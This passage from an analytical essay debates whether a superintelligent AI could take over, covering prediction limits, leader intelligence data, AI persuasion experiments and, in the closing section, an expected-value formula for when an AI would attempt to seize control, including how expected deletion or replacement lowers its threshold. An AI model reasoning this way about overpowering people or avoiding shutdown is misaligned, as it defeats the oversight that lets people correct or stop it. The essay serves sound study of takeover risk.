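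One reader objected that chess is less tidy than Lee suggests. No program can search the whole game, so engines win by judging which lines are worth examining, as people do in messier situations. AI also outplays almost all humans at StarCraft, a war game in which each side sees only part of the map. But the StarCraft programs practised on enormous numbers of complete games, which isn't possible for real wars.

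Lee also asked Bostrom about the problem of trial and error, and Bostrom replied that a more intelligent designer would need fewer trials. It could pick a design that works even if some measurements are slightly off, like toy bricks that click into place. That seems right for some problems, though somebody would still have to build the design to be sure it works.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a related argument, based on the limits of prediction, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They think that forecasts about companies and countries, like weather forecasts, do no better than a simple rule of thumb once they look far enough ahead, however sophisticated they are. A strategy that depends on many moves and countermoves over several years would therefore gain little from extra intelligence. An AI's advantage would be greatest in work that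 people can judge fairly soon, such as engineering.

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other consisting entirely of AI. They expect the all-AI firm to have little or no advantage. In their view, a hostile AI with long-term goals would face people who had powerful AI tools of their own, so comparing it with unaided people exaggerates its chances.

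### Clever people don't rule

Barak and Edelman support this with the army entrance test scores of Swedish men in various jobs. The scale has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Doctors averaged 7.4 and economists 7.0, compared with 6.7 for chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees, 6.4 for members of parliament and 6.2 for mayors. The chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick thinking were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top one in a thousand.

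The figures do show that cleverness isn't enough to put someone in charge. But the leaders scored well above average, and those who ran large firms scored higher than those who ran small ones. The data cover who gets these jobs, which depends on ambition, contacts and luck as well as ability, but not how well a much more intelligent leader would do. The people in the sample also differ far less from one another than a superintelligence might differ from all of them. A clever person also has only one body and 24 hours in a day, so a brilliant economist can't run every ministry at once.

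### Why an AI might win anyway

To win, an AI would only have to be better than its opponents, not perfect. The chess engine Leela lost games to Liang and Nakamura but still won its knight-odds and rook-odds matches against them.

Unpredictability also matters less in a contest of many small decisions. Suppose an AI has a 55% chance of winning each round, and the rounds are independent. It has an 84% chance of winning most of 101 rounds and a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001. A casino makes money this way without being able to predict a single spin of the roulette wheel. The advantage disappears if one bad round can ruin the player. An agent that can keep correcting its course, as with the pinball, may not need long-range forecasts at all.

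A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay pointed out that an AI would need only one long-range strategy that works, so showing that most such strategies fail isn't enough. But the AI would also have to recognise the right one in advance, and its limited foresight would make that harder. Barak and Edelman's scenario also requires people to have trustworthy AI tools about as capable as the hostile system, and to act on their advice in time.

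An AI would also have advantages other than intelligence in the narrow sense. One that made decisions no better than a competent official's, but a hundred times as fast, could do a day's thinking in about 15 minutes. A thousand copies could attend a thousand meetings and then share what they learned. Barak and Edelman think people outdo chimpanzees more because we pass on what we learn than because each of us is cleverer, and that Newton got further than Archimedes because he lived later. This counts against their conclusion, since AIs that can copy knowledge to one another would have the same kind of advantage over us. But the copies would also share weaknesses, and KataGo's defeats at Go show that a weaker player can find and exploit one.

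People dominate other animals despite making mistakes all the time. Chimpanzees are stronger than humans, but their survival in the wild now depends mostly on human decisions. This is good evidence that a species can gain overwhelming power without being infallible, but weaker evidence that such a species is invincible. In 1932 the Australian army sent soldiers with machine guns to stop emus from eating farmers' wheat, and gave up after killing perhaps a thousand of some 20,000 birds. People have also failed to wipe out rats, though they did eradicate smallpox. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because people design AI, train it and control its electricity supply, while chimpanzees never had that kind of influence over humans.

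How much better than people could an AI become? Sotala treats intelligence as the ability to learn from few observations which actions will further one's goals. People become experts by practising and finding out how well they did, so in fields that give poor feedback, experienced practitioners are hardly better than novices. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau in which weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well, while court judges, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts perform badly. Weather forecasters face much the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right.

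This suggests another explanation for why long-range strategy is so hard. A national leader may make only a few major decisions in a career and wait years for the results, and so has little chance to learn. An AI that could pool the results of thousands of such decisions might become much better at them than any person, unless the outcomes are too chaotic for anyone to predict. Either too little experience or unpredictable outcomes could explain why human strategists perform poorly. Sotala concludes that AI could improve substantially on human intelligence by simulating situations and recognising patterns better than people do, and that one can't rule out a rapid gain in real-world abilities.

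### Forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that in some fields trained people already perform about as well as unavoidable error allows, which leaves little room for AI to do better. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. By the autumn of 2026, AI was roughly as good as professionals at forecasting, so that part of the prediction had not clearly been proved wrong.

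Barak and Edelman were sceptical about persuasion too, and remarked that superior intelligence is little help in getting a dog to give up a bone. The best evidence comes from four experiments at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, first published in June 2026 and since revised. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. A control group discussed a non-political topic with an AI.

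Compared with that control group, the AI shifted opinions by about 13 points. Every group of human persuaders did worse:

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
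| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

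The AI's lead seems to have come from how much information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters vanished. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Pace also mattered a great deal in handicap chess.

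In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers questioned many of the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the first three experiments. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The experiment with donations had no detectable lasting effect.

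The conditions also favored the AI. People had agreed to read text from a stranger for about 14 minutes, and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared answers or type while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test face-to-face conversation, or persuaders the participants already knew and trusted.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still holds if taken literally, because giving a few pence to a good cause is hardly acting against one's own interests. But their reason for it looks weaker. An AI shifted opinions one and a half times as far as elite debaters did, so the debaters were not close to the limit of what anyone can achieve in a text conversation. Still, a shift of 13 points that mostly fades within a year does not show that an AI could talk anyone into anything.

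### One chance each?

Yudkowsky has long argued that people may have only one chance to get a powerful AI right. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but if the first AI able to overpower humanity wanted to do so, there might be nobody left to learn from the mistake.

One can turn this argument round. An AI that tried to overpower humanity would also be doing something nobody had done before. It could not rehearse the whole attempt, it would not know everything that mattered, and people might shut it down if it failed. An AI that understood this would hesitate. Suppose it values success at *W*, failure at *F*, and leaving people in charge at *C*. An attempt with probability *p* of success is worth making only if

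*p* > (*C* − *F*) / (*W* − *F*).

If success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and leaving people in charge 90, it should try to take control only if its chance of success exceeds 90%. If it expects people to delete it soon, leaving them in charge might be worth only 10, and any chance above 10% would be enough. So the risk of failure deters an AI that has a lot to lose, though one that overestimates its chances might still act too soon.

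The two sides face different risks, though. An AI might be able to wait until its chances had improved, whereas people take their risk as soon as they give a powerful system real control. But waiting is also risky for the AI, since its developers might discover its aims or replace it with a newer model. The consequences of failure differ too. By definition, people could not recover from the failure that Yudkowsky describes. An AI's failed attempt would be final only if people noticed it and managed to stop the system, which could still do enormous harm before it was stopped.

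The "one chance" limit applies to each AI separately, and developers will go on building new ones. If 20 systems in turn each make one attempt with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. But if people learned enough from every failure to halve the next system's chances, the total risk would stay below 10% however many systems followed.
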